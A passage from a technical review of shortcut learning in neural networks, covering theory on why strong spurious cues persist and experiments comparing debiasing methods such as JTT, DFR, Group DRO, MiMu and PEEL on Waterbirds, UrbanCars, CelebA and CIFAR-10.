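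Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that the aligned examples stop contributing. They tested it on coloured digits whose colours mostly matched the label in training and mostly contradicted it in testing. Accuracy rose from 23.7% with standard training to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. They chose the settings using the test conditions, so the result shows what the method can do under favourable tuning.

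The new network still used colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, it scored 9.4%, the same as the standard network. It did better on complete images because it had also learned the digits' shapes and made less confident predictions from colour. In the linear model, too, a strong shortcut can stay while the core feature outweighs it.

#### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

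Limiting confidence removes only part of the preference for strong shortcuts. Lim and colleagues analysed a linear model trained on squared error, which does not reward ever wider margins. Their examples form clusters. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the error in the direction of a cluster after training time $t$ is proportional to

$$e^{-(\pi+v)t},$$

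where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data and $v$ is the variance within clusters. The quantity $\pi + v$ is the eigenvalue of that direction in the neural tangent kernel. After training, the direction's weight is $\pi/(\pi+v)$.

Suppose a shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of examples. Each of the two aligned clusters then holds 47.5% of the data, and each of the two conflicting clusters holds 2.5%. If the variance within clusters is 0.1, the error for the conflicting clusters is still at 37% of its initial value when the error for the aligned clusters has fallen to 1%. More training does not close the gap completely, because the final weights are 0.83 for the aligned clusters and 0.20 for the conflicting ones. These weights follow the ridge shrinkage formula, with the variance within clusters in place of the penalty. If the variance were only 0.001, the final weights would be almost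 equal.

Lim and colleagues also proved that a very strong penalty on outputs, as in spectral decoupling, leads to the same decision boundary as squared error, so it doesn't remove the preference for the larger clusters. They note that moving a cluster's centre further from the origin speeds up learning but can reduce the final weight, so learning speed doesn't always predict final influence.

#### When a network forgets a shortcut

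Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, separately varied how hard a shortcut was to learn and how often it matched the label. Their inputs were strings of +1s and −1s, and a typical feature was the product of certain entries. In their main example, the shortcut was the product of 4 entries and the core feature was the product of 10, which is much harder to learn. The network received new examples at every step, so it could not memorise a small set of counterexamples.

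When the shortcut agreed with the label about 60% of the time, the network learned it and then partly forgot it as it learned the core feature. The weights on the neurons that responded to the shortcut shrank, and a retrained last layer recovered the shortcut less accurately. With high agreement, the shortcut stayed even when Qiu and colleagues added a penalty on the weights.

Strong shortcuts also delayed learning of the core feature. The delay was small up to a certain level of agreement and then increased sharply. But with unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at 99% agreement.

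Qiu and colleagues explain the slowdown with a calculation. A network that has learned only the shortcut does best by giving it a score equal to the shortcut's log-odds, which is its salience in Alavi's noisy model. Each aligned example then has an influence of $1-\rho$ and each conflicting one $\rho$, so the average is $2\rho(1-\rho)$, compared with ½ without the shortcut. The shortcut therefore multiplies the initial push towards the core feature by $4\rho(1-\rho)$, the same factor by which reweighting reduces the useful sample size.

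Their formula for the loss also gives the score that the shortcut should keep once the network has learned the core feature. If $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_s$ are the scores for the core feature and the shortcut, the loss is

$$-\rho\log\sigma(\gamma_c+\gamma_s) - (1-\rho)\log\sigma(\gamma_c-\gamma_s).$$

For a large fixed $\gamma_c$, the best $\gamma_s$ is close to half the log-odds.

| Agreement | Shortcut's score before the core is learned | Push towards the core, compared with no shortcut | Best shortcut score once the core is well learned |
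|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 96% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 64% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 19% | 1.47 |
| 99.5% | 5.29 | 2% | 2.65 |

This calculation alone doesn't explain why the network forgot only the weak shortcut, because the score halves at every level of agreement. It does show that much more of a strong shortcut is worth keeping. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the neurons devoted to a strong shortcut are also harder for gradient descent to retrain.

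The shortcut's neurons were mostly separate from those for the core feature, so retraining the last layer can reduce their weight without damaging the others. In tests, a small amount of balanced data brought the largest improvement. A shortage of counterexamples is therefore less serious for last-layer retraining than for training a whole network, provided the network has already learned the core feature.

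#### The XOR theorem

Most of these calculations simplify the network or its training, but *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* follows an ordinary two-layer network through training. At first, the parts of the network that respond to the shortcut and to the core feature both grow exponentially. The shortcut gets a much larger early boost because, unlike either core input, it predicts the label by itself. Later, the network's confidence on aligned examples makes the core feature's growth exponentially smaller.

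This suppression is proved only for extreme shortcuts, whose share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When the share stays fixed, a simplified model with one neuron predicts that the core feature eventually overtakes the shortcut. The core feature grows at the rate

$$2\rho(1-\rho)\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

If the core feature's initial size is 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 11 units of training time at 80% agreement, 18 at 95% and 103 at 99.5%. In simulations of the full network, the core feature also overtook the shortcut when there were enough conflicting examples, but the network never completely lost the shortcut.

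#### When more data displaces a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict how much data a network needs before it switches to the core feature. They treat learning as compression. The total cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the number needed to correct its predictions on each training example. A simple shortcut has a low fixed cost but a higher cost per example, so the core feature becomes cheaper when the number of examples exceeds

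$$N = \frac{\text{extra bits to describe the core rule}}{\text{bits it saves per example}}.$$

Suppose the core rule predicts every label but takes 1,900 more bits to describe than the shortcut. A shortcut that agrees with the label 80% of the time needs an extra 0.72 bits per example to encode the labels, so the switch to the core rule comes at about 2,600 examples. At 95% agreement it comes at about 6,600, and at 99.5% at about 42,000.

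Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits that also had a colour and a watermark. They estimated each rule's fixed cost by training networks on one informative feature at a time, then used these estimates to predict when networks would switch between features. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks changed gradually and used both features near the switching point.

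The networks relied most on the digits at intermediate amounts of data, and with more data they shifted to the watermarks. The watermarks allowed better predictions than the digits alone, but the networks had to memorise a set of patterns to use them. A shortcut that is complicated but very predictive can therefore appear late, and collecting more of the same data will strengthen it.

### Early learning also makes detection easier

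The properties that make a strong shortcut hard to unlearn also help a reference model find it. Fazla and Hashemi derived a condition under which early losses separate aligned from conflicting examples:

$$\beta_s(2\rho-1) > \beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature as learning signals. If it holds, then early in training the expected loss is below $\log 2$, the loss of an even guess, for aligned examples and above it for conflicting ones. A shortcut with twice the core feature's strength meets the condition when it agrees with the label more than 75% of the time.

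Such a shortcut is harder to correct by reweighting when it agrees with the label more often, and harder to detect when it agrees less often. At 99.5% agreement, the 50 conflicting examples in 10,000 should be identifiable from their early losses, but each needs a weight of 199. At 60% agreement, each of the 4,000 conflicting examples needs a weight of only 1.5, but their early losses don't distinguish them from the rest.

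Qiu and colleagues found the same limit when they tested JTT and a similar method. Both methods identified the conflicting examples well when the shortcut was much simpler than the core feature. When the shortcut and core feature were closer in complexity, the network learned them at the same time. Of all the examples that either conflicted or were selected by the methods, fewer than half were in both groups, and giving the selected examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. Lim and colleagues note that a stronger shortcut can also hide a weaker one from their measure of availability.

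Editing every image to randomise a shortcut creates counterexamples, so large weights aren't needed. With a procedure like PEEL, a shortcut that agrees highly with the label is therefore easier to detect and no harder to edit.

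## Experiments that remove one planted shortcut and keep another

A direct test of the worry about strong shortcuts requires training two networks on images with two known shortcuts, one with only the first shortcut removed and the other with only the second removed. If the worry is right, the network that keeps the stronger shortcut should generalise worse. Zhao and colleagues trained networks with either of two shortcuts and with both, but the removal methods they tested did not target one shortcut at a time. Li and colleagues applied removal methods to each cue in UrbanCars separately. Alavi ran the full test, using edits that change one shortcut and nothing else.

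### A watermark planted in ImageNet-9

Zhao and colleagues used ImageNet-9, which has about 45,000 training photographs in nine broad classes. They gave each class its own watermark, a word such as "Copyright" or "License", and varied its font, size and position. They trained a large Transformer on five versions of the images: objects alone, objects with backgrounds, objects with watermarks, objects with both, and objects with backgrounds and two watermarks. They then tested the model with a random background, a random watermark, or both.

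Training on objects alone gave the best results overall, training with watermarks gave worse results, and training with backgrounds gave the worst. Zhao and colleagues therefore call the background the strong shortcut and the watermark the weak one. Their claim that strong shortcuts generalise worse is partly circular, since they call the background strong because it generalised worst.

Networks trained with both cues scored in between, so leaving out the watermark made the network worse, as feared. But two of the three tests added watermarks, which a network trained without them had never seen, and their unfamiliarity could also have lowered its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The network may rely less on the background when a watermark is available, or it may learn the relation between background and watermark as a third shortcut.

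#### What MiMu changed

The MiMu method was then used to train on images with backgrounds and watermarks. It is designed to weaken every shortcut at once, so the results show which cue lost more influence, but not what happens when only one is removed. The middle column of results is for MiMu's first Transformer alone, which has the calibration penalty but no random masking.

| Test images | Standard training | First Transformer only | Full MiMu | Gain from full MiMu |
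|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation images | 98.0% | 97.5% | 97.8% | −0.1 |
| Random background | 77.1% | 79.5% | 80.2% | 3.1 |
| Random watermark | 73.6% | 80.7% | 80.4% | 6.8 |
| Both random | 74.2% | 77.9% | 78.7% | 4.5 |

MiMu improved on standard training by more than twice as much when the watermark was random as when the background was. This means MiMu mainly removed the weaker shortcut if the watermark is the weaker one, as supposed, but standard training scored lower with a random watermark than with a random background. If each test changed only the cue it is named after, randomizing the watermark lowered the network's score by 24 points and randomizing the background lowered it by 21. In that case, the network relied more on the watermark, and MiMu helped most against the stronger shortcut.

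The tests may not have changed one cue at a time. Zhao and colleagues built all three from Mixed-Rand, a version of ImageNet-9 that puts every object on a background from a random class. If the watermark test kept those backgrounds, they caused most of the drop and the watermark added only about 3 points. That would explain why models with standard training scored almost the same on the watermark test as on the test with both cues. In that case, MiMu removed at least half of the watermark's effect but only about a sixth of the background's, which is close to the failure it was meant to prevent.

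Most of the improvement came from the first Transformer. Adding the second, with its random mask and aligned attention, raised accuracy with random backgrounds by 0.7 points (about 29 of the 4,185 test images) and lowered accuracy with random watermarks by 0.4 points (about 16 images). Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a better balance between the strong shortcut and the weak one. They do not report how much the results vary between runs.

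None of the nine methods compared with MiMu changed accuracy on any of the three tests by more than 0.6 points. These included JTT, EIIL and DebiAN, which depend on conflicting examples. Each class had a fixed watermark word, so probably no training image had a misleading watermark.

A second data set isolates the watermark better. Zhao and colleagues added a different web address to the training images of each of 200 ImageNet classes, then tested the network on artistic renditions with and without a misleading address. The misleading address reduced the standard network's accuracy from 38.8% to 38.2%, and MiMu's from 42.5% to 42.1%. The standard network had hardly used this watermark, so MiMu had little to remove.

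### UrbanCars with one shortcut targeted

UrbanCars allows a better comparison because its two shortcuts are equally predictive. In experiments by Li and colleagues, models given standard training lost 15.3 points of accuracy when only the background was misleading, 11.2 when only the object was, and 69.2 when both were. By this measure, the background was the stronger shortcut.

Li and colleagues used six methods first against one shortcut and then against the other, the two being the background and the object. For JTT and EIIL, they stopped training the reference model after one epoch to target the background and after two to target the object. The other four methods, Group DRO, DFR, domain-independent training and subsampling, used labels for one shortcut. Domain-independent training fits a separate output layer for each value of the labelled shortcut, and subsampling discards images until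 the labelled groups are equally large.

The table shows the change in accuracy when only the untargeted cue misleads, and when both cues mislead.

| Method | Background targeted: object misleads | Background targeted: both mislead | Object targeted: background misleads | Object targeted: both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | −13.3 | −40.1 | −23.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL | −24.7 | −44.9 | −21.5 | −49.6 |
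| Domain-independent training | −27.0 | −25.2 | −36.1 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | −36.4 | −35.8 | −60.2 | −62.4 |
| DFR | −13.6 | −58.9 | −19.1 | −64.9 |
| Group DRO | −26.9 | −56.5 | −31.4 | −54.9 |

When both cues were misleading, five of the six methods did worse after targeting the object and leaving the background, while Group DRO did 1.6 points better. The average difference across all six was about 10 points. The JTT figure of 40.1 is uncertain because an appendix to the paper lists 37.6 for the same setting.

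Some of these methods removed their target only partly. A network that no longer uses the object should lose as many points when only the background misleads as when both cues do, because a misleading object cannot hurt it. Domain-independent training and subsampling nearly meet this condition, whether they target the object or the background. For example, after targeting the object, domain-independent training lost 36.1 points on one set of images and 35.8 on the other. These two methods therefore give the cleanest comparison, and in both, keeping the background was worse than keeping the object, by 10.6 and 26.6 points.

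Group DRO, the one exception to the pattern, does not meet the condition. After it targeted the object, the network lost 31.4 points when only the background was misleading and 54.9 when both cues were, so the object still affected many decisions. Group DRO therefore left much of both shortcuts in place.

Every method in the table did better than standard training when both cues misled, even when the method left the stronger cue in place. The drawback appeared on images where only the untargeted cue misled. Removing the object cue increased the loss caused by a misleading background from about 15 points to between 19 and 60. Li and colleagues describe this as amplified reliance on the background. But the loss can also grow without any increase in reliance, as in Alavi's linear model, because the object no longer helps the network reach the right answer.

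Subsampling to balance the groups for one shortcut also leaves only 800 of the 8,000 training images, so the network has much less to learn the car's shape from. The untargeted cue still matches the car in 95% of those images. Balancing for both shortcuts leaves about 80 images. The drop in accuracy when both cues mislead then shrinks to 6.3 points, but accuracy on images with the same group proportions as the original training set falls to 71.1%.

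#### Which shortcut goes when nobody chooses

Li and colleagues also tested general training methods that target neither cue in particular. These results bear more directly on which shortcut goes first.

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | −15.0 | −3.6 | −36.1 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
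| Noise and grey patches | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| AugMix | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 |
| Learning from Failure | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |

Spectral decoupling is a penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed to counter gradient starvation. It removed two thirds of the object gap but left the background gap almost unchanged, which is the outcome Zhao and colleagues feared. The combined gap still fell by nearly half, so reducing reliance on the weaker shortcut alone was useful here.

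CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area, was much more harmful. The object gap shrank, but the background gap tripled and the combined gap grew to 86.5 points. The network correctly classified only about 10% of the images in which both cues were misleading. This is probably because almost any rectangle contains some background, while few contain the whole object. Unlike removing a shortcut in the linear model, CutMix appears to have made the remaining shortcut more useful for fitting the training labels.

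The "noise and grey patches" method trains on some image copies with noise replacing everything outside the car, and on others with grey replacing the car. This removed the object cue completely but not the background cue. Learning from Failure and AugMix, which combines several random distortions of an image, instead reduced the background gap and increased the object gap, though AugMix increased it by less than a point. These methods therefore don't all remove the cues in the same order.

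Li and colleagues added a second biased network to Learning from Failure, hoping that the two networks would find different shortcuts, but all three gaps were slightly larger than with standard training. Training JTT's reference model longer, for 40 to 60 epochs as in the original tests on Waterbirds, left the gaps about the same as with standard training.

### Treating both shortcuts together

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, requires someone to name the shortcuts and supply a way of editing each one. It doesn't need to know which images contain a misleading cue. On UrbanCars it works as follows:

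1. Cut out the car and the object, and fill the holes with repeated pieces of the surrounding background.
2. Make background-edited images by pasting a car and an object from one class onto a background from the other. Make object-edited images by taking only the object from the other class.
3. Train three last layers on top of one shared network, using the original images for the first, background-edited images for the second and object-edited images for the third.
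4. Train a further layer to recognise which kind of edit an image has had.

For a new image $x$, the method combines the three layers' scores $z_d(x)$ according to the estimated probability of each kind of image $d$:

$$z(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, z_d(x)$$

The separate layers are meant to keep one kind of edit from interfering with another. The layer that recognises edits needs information about both the background and the object, so its training signal is stopped before it reaches the shared network. Otherwise, that signal would train the network to represent the cues that the method is meant to suppress.

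The shared network learns from all three kinds of image. If these are equally common, the background agrees with the car in 95% of the originals, 5% of the background-edited images and 95% of the object-edited ones, or 65% overall. The object also agrees with the car in 65% of images overall. Both shortcuts are still informative, but the log-odds of agreement fall from 2.94 to 0.62 for each.

Last Layer Ensemble had an in-distribution accuracy of 96.7%, a background gap of 2.1 points, an object gap of 2.7 and a combined gap of 5.9. Letting the edit-recognising layer train the shared network raised the combined gap to 7.7. Freezing the shared network after standard training and fitting only the last layers raised the combined gap to 43.3, so most of the improvement came from changes to the network's features.

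Li and colleagues always used both edits, so their experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a shortcut that nobody had listed.

### Removing exactly one shortcut from bird photographs

Alavi built images from separate layers, so an edit could replace one shortcut without changing anything else. The first data set adds a semi-transparent watermark to Waterbirds. The background matches the bird's class in 95% of training images, and the watermark does in 90%. Alavi then trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on the task with neither shortcut randomised, with only one randomised, and with both randomised. In the standard network, the background's measured salience was 4.4 and the watermark's was 2.6.

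| Shortcut removed | Worst-group accuracy | Errors in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 33.5% |
| Watermark only | 85.8% | 14.2% |
| Background only | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Both | 98.2% | 1.8% |

Keeping the background, the stronger shortcut, was worse, as Zhao and colleagues expected. The network that kept it made more than twice as many errors in its worst group as the one that kept the watermark. Even so, removing only the watermark eliminated more than half of the errors. In the linear model, whole groups go from wrong to right when the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts. With real photographs, the improvement is gradual because some birds are easier to recognise than others.

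Each removal also lowered accuracy on some images. Removing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Removing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. The linear model predicts both losses, because the removed cue had pointed to the correct bird in those images. Across all the ways of removing one more shortcut, 12 of 16 group accuracies changed consistently by at least one percentage point, and all 12 changed in the predicted direction.

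Keeping the background did more damage than keeping the watermark. The background was more predictive and also larger in the image, so the experiment does not show which property caused the greater damage.

A remaining shortcut also made the network more sensitive to faulty edits. Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the edited images and kept the old label. With only the background shortcut removed, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, because the watermark still matched the old labels and the new birds did not. With both shortcuts removed, the network still scored 96.9% at an error rate of 10%, or 85.9% if training included the penalty for inconsistent predictions. The penalty lowered the score because it also pushes the network to treat two different birds as the same.

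#### The order of discovery

Given a fixed list of edits, PEEL found both the background and the watermark in its first round. The version that looks for shortcuts by analyzing the network's mistakes was tested with exact edits to carry out its suggestions. It found both shortcuts in the first round in four of five runs. In the fifth run, it first found only the background. Removing the background raised worst-group accuracy to 93.5%, and the second round then found the watermark and raised accuracy to 98.1%.

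The delay in the fifth run came from the language models, not from the test that compares the effects of edits. The models had suggested no explanation involving a watermark, so the test had none to check in the first round. Still, none of the five runs removed the watermark first and left the background, the order that would have done the most damage.

### Four and eight shortcuts

The task in Alavi's second data set is to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four planted shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of the training images. This network had no pretraining. Standard training reached 99.2% accuracy on images with the same shortcut proportions as the training set and 0% on the worst group.

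The animals were hard to recognise. A network with all four shortcuts removed scored about 73%, or log-odds of 1.0, compared with 2.9 for a shortcut that is right 95% of the time. By the additive rule, any one remaining shortcut should outweigh the animal. Removing three shortcuts and keeping the tint gave a worst-group accuracy of 20.5%, compared with 70.9% when all four were removed. On the bird photographs, where the core feature was much easier to recognise, keeping one shortcut had lowered accuracy by 5 or 12 points.

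Alavi tested all 16 combinations of removed and remaining shortcuts. Each additional removal raised the worst group's margin, and 97.6% of the significant changes in individual groups were in the predicted direction. When the newly removed shortcut had been correct and a remaining one was misleading, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

One prediction failed, because groups in which the procedure had already removed every misleading shortcut lost 8.5 points instead of staying the same. Most of the loss came when the procedure removed the last shortcut. In these images, the network had the animal itself wrong, but a correct shortcut had still led it to the right label. The linear model can explain this only if the core feature is sometimes wrong.

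PEEL found all four shortcuts in every run and ranked them almost exactly by salience (rank correlation 0.96). Its worst-group accuracy was 71.3%. Methods that rely on conflicting examples did much worse, with JTT at 0.2%, Group DRO at 34.4% and DFR at 43.6%, although all three used group labels. With four independent shortcuts and 8,000 training images, the expected number of images in which all four mislead is 0.05, so the worst group usually had no training images.

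#### When the remaining shortcuts hide one another

Alavi then added four more shortcuts and removed only the first four. Training the network to ignore those four did not teach it to ignore shortcuts in general. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on average in groups where only the added shortcuts misled the network. Of these 15 groups, 11 got significantly worse and none improved.

On the same data set, a test that counts changed predictions found no shortcut in three of five runs, so the procedure stopped too early and left all eight in place, regardless of strength. When the test reversed one shortcut, the other seven usually kept the prediction from changing. PEEL's margin test found all eight, and the finished network reached 71.2% on the worst group.

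A different tool did remove some shortcuts and miss others. Alavi replaced the list of edits with a network that learns to edit images, similar in purpose to Müller and colleagues' lens. Most versions painted over the cat or dog, and the automatic check accepted 79% of the edits that had damaged the animal. A version that could change each pixel only slightly found real shortcuts, but mainly the tint and the grating, which are faint and cover the whole image. The limit on edit size determined which shortcuts it could find, regardless of how much the classifier relied on them. It reduced the tint's salience from 2.9–5.8 to 0.3–0.6, then stopped after one round, with worst-group accuracy still at 0%.

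#### A network that never learned the core feature

Alavi also ran PEEL on the last layer alone, leaving the rest of the network as standard training had produced it. This recovered most of the benefit on the bird photographs, with a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%. On the cats and dogs, worst-group accuracy was only 19.0%.

The bird network had already learned to represent birds from pretraining on ImageNet, so training a new last layer was nearly enough. The other network had trained only on images with four easy shortcuts and had barely learned to represent the animals. Retraining the whole network on edited images raised its worst-group accuracy to 71.3%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 99.2% to about 73% because the network could no longer use the shortcuts on images where they gave the right answer.

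### The UrbanCars rerun

Results on Alavi's rebuilt version of UrbanCars cast some doubt on which of its two shortcuts is stronger. A network trained the standard way lost 8.3 points when only the background was misleading and 10.1 when only the object was, whereas Li and colleagues found a larger loss for the background. Editing the images also showed a larger effect for the background. Swapping it changed the network's margin by about 5.0 on average and changed 22.9% of predictions, while swapping the object changed the margin by about 4.5 and changed 18.0% of predictions.

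Li and colleagues trained for up to 300 epochs and used labelled validation images to pick the best epoch, while Alavi trained for 100 epochs and, for standard training, used the last one. Small differences in how the images were put together may also have mattered. In both studies the two shortcuts are fairly close in strength, so UrbanCars is not a severe test of what happens when a dominant shortcut stays.

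In the rerun, JTT removed the background shortcut and kept the object shortcut. It lost 1.2 points when the background was misleading, 16.4 when the object was, and 16.5 when both were. Sebra lost 3.8 points with a misleading background and 14.8 with a misleading object, though the object figure varied by 8 points between runs. Both methods appear to have weakened the shortcut whose edits had the larger effect.

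DFR did far better in Alavi's experiment than in the original study by Li and colleagues. With labels for both shortcuts, its combined gap was 3.6 points, compared with 45.2 in the original. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer on a balanced subset of about 80 training images, whereas Alavi used a balanced validation set of 1,000. The original result therefore reflects the shortage of balanced images more than the network's features.

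PEEL's exact edits removed both shortcuts. The background gap was 0.5 points and the object gap was 2.1 points. Accuracy was slightly higher than usual when both cues misled, and worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 94.1%.

When PEEL used generated edits instead of exact ones, it accidentally removed the weaker cue (the object) and kept the stronger one (the background). The image generator repainted everything around the car, which changed the type of object in about 70% of edits but the type of background in only 28% to 43%, because a repainted street often still looked like a street. In the first run, the object gap shrank to 2.8 points and the background gap grew to 12.1. The combined gap fell from 61.4 to 22.6, and worst-group accuracy rose to 65.1%, about 29 points below the result with exact edits. Two later runs, each with its own search for shortcuts, reached worst-group accuracies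 of 74.4% and 76.8%.

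## Experiments that vary the strength of a shortcut

The planted-shortcut experiments compared cues of fixed strength. Other researchers have weakened a single cue by making it rarer, less reliable or fainter, then measured how much a network relies on it and how well removal methods work. If strong shortcuts are the ones that remain after removal, the weaker versions should be easier to remove.

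### Eyeglasses on a tenth of the men

The clearest evidence against this comes from Mulchandani and Kim, who trained a network to tell men from women in CelebA photographs. When nobody in the training set wore glasses, the network classified women with glasses well. When 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses, its accuracy on women with glasses fell sharply.

Mulchandani and Kim then tried to find the photographs with glasses as JTT and similar methods do. They trained a network briefly, with a strong penalty on large weights, and checked which images it already classified correctly. This works when most of a class carries the cue, but here they could not tell which men wore glasses, even when half of them did.

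Glasses were a weak cue only in that few training images contained them. The training set had no women with glasses, so a reweighting method that identified the cue would still have had no such examples to upweight.

### Easy and hard images

A second experiment shows that reliance also depends on which images carry the cue. Mulchandani and Kim used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a vertical line through the middle of the image as the shortcut. They first trained a network on unmarked images for ten epochs and scored the difficulty of each image as

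$$\lVert p - y \rVert_2,$$

where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. They then added the line to 100 images of one class, which is 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network. To test it, they added the line to images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the marked class.

When the 100 easiest images contained the line, the network made almost no mistakes on marked test images because of it, even with the largest version of the line. The network used the line in the first half of training and then stopped. When the 100 hardest images contained the line, the network in the worst case misclassified nearly all the marked test images, and its reliance on the line stayed the same or grew in the second half of training.

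Gradient starvation can explain the difference. On the easy images, the core feature already reduces the loss, which leaves little gradient for learning the line as a shortcut. Hard images influence training for longer, and the line is a simple way to reduce their loss.

The effect was similar in text, though marking easy examples also lowered accuracy somewhat. Mulchandani and Kim added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictory sentence pairs in MultiNLI, then tested the model on other kinds of pairs with the same word added. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% when no training pairs were marked this way, 55.2% when the easiest pairs were, and 1.0% when the hardest were.

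In these comparisons the cue was equally common, predictive and easy to extract, so none of those measures of strength would have predicted which network relied on it.

### Pruning the hardest images

Because a few hard images cause most of the model's reliance on the shortcut, Mulchandani and Kim tried removing them before training. In the CelebA task, removing the hardest tenth of the photographs with glasses, about 1% of the training set, greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing the easiest 97% of those photographs did not help, although it made glasses far rarer in the training set.

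That test required labels showing who wore glasses, but the practical version does not. A weak cue hardly changes how difficult an image is, so the photographs with glasses were spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest. Removing the hardest images of each class therefore also removes the harmful ones with glasses. This improved accuracy on women with glasses.

A strong cue makes the images that carry it easier to learn, so the same procedure would backfire. In one version of the CIFAR-10 test, the line caused the network to misclassify 58% of the marked test images, and almost all the marked training images were in the easier half. In a version with a weaker line, which caused it to misclassify 14%, the marked training images were spread evenly across the easier and harder halves. On Waterbirds, where the background is a strong cue, the hardest images mostly show birds on the wrong background,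 and the network learns to ignore the background from these images.

For strong cues, Mulchandani and Kim therefore use labels for the cue and prune only the hardest aligned examples. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9%, about the same as DFR's 90.2%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. On MultiNLI, it raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 75.9%, though Group DRO reached 77.7%.

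JTT gives extra weight to many of the hard images that label-free pruning would discard. The extra weight helps against a strong cue but would probably strengthen the shortcut if the cue is weak, which is a problem for anyone who doesn't know how strong the cue is.

### Deleting the examples after training

In an earlier study, *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested whether a network forgets a rare cue once the training examples containing it are removed. They added a pattern to a few training images of one class, such as the zeros in a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and measured the share of test images for which adding it raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 10 percentage points.

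When the pattern was strong random noise across the whole image, one to three marked examples were enough to raise this share significantly. Smaller patterns had less effect. Across seven patterns, the numerical size of the pattern and the network's average response had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the data set. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem.

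These results seem to conflict with the finding that marked easy images do little harm, since most handwritten digits are easy. But Yang and colleagues counted shifts in probability, while Mulchandani and Kim counted wrong decisions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the drop in accuracy on marked images became larger only at around 10 to 100 marked training examples.

To test forgetting, they took networks that had trained for 70 epochs with 3 to 100 marked images, then trained them for another 70 epochs without those images. The networks responded to the pattern about as strongly as before. A mathematical approximation of what the network would have learned without the deleted images did not remove the response to the pattern either.

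The likely reason is that the remaining images never contained the pattern, so training did not penalize the network for relying on it. The learning rate may also have mattered. It had fallen to a thousandth of its initial value by the end of the original training, and if the researchers kept it there, the weights could hardly change.

Pruning worked in Mulchandani and Kim's experiments because they trained a new network on the pruned data. If a staged scheme drops examples while continuing to train the same network, the network may not forget what it learned from them. The scheme would need to train on images in which the cue is misleading, or start again with a new network.

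Yang and colleagues found that penalising large weights and adding noise to the inputs reduced reliance on the pattern with little loss of accuracy, although neither removed it completely. This fits the ridge calculation, in which a uniform penalty shrinks a weak cue more than a strong one.

### Fewer conflicting examples

The evidence that strong cues are harder to correct comes mainly from experiments that vary how often the cue agrees with the label. *Learning from Failure* reports accuracy at four levels of agreement on two data sets. The cue is the colour of the digit in one, and a type of corruption, such as fog or pixelation, applied to CIFAR-10 photographs in the other. The table shows accuracy on test images where the cue conflicts with the label.

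| Agreement in training | Digits: standard training | Digits: Learning from Failure | Digits: Group DRO | Photographs: standard training | Photographs: Learning from Failure | Photographs: Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75.2% | 85.8% | 83.1% | 39.4% | 59.6% | 49.0% |
| 98% | 58.1% | 80.7% | 74.3% | 22.7% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| 99% | 44.8% | 74.2% | 69.6% | 14.2% | 39.6% | 28.0% |
| 99.5% | 28.2% | 63.5% | 57.1% | 10.5% | 28.6% | 24.4% |

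Every method did worse as the cue became more predictive. Even Group DRO, which uses labels for the cue, lost about 25 points on both data sets, so failure to detect the cue doesn't fully explain the decline.

On the digits, though, Learning from Failure recovered between 50% and 59% of the lost accuracy at every level of agreement, with no decline as the cue became more predictive. The loss is measured against the 96.4% that a network trained on unbiased digits scored on a balanced test set. On the photographs, where the target is 80.0%, the share recovered fell from 50% at 95% agreement to 26% at 99.5%. The shortage of conflicting examples probably matters more in the photographs because their core feature is harder to learn.

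*Learning from Failure* also varied how visible the cue was, keeping agreement at 99%. On a balanced test set of corrupted photographs, the accuracy of standard training fell from 35.4% with the mildest corruption to 22.7% with the most severe. The accuracy of Learning from Failure fell from 52.1% to 41.4%. Its advantage stayed between 17 and 19 points throughout, so a more visible cue did more damage but wasn't clearly harder to correct. Severe corruption also hides the object, which could account for some of the decline. On the digits, making the colours more distinct had little effect on either method.

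#### When the cue is rare or absent

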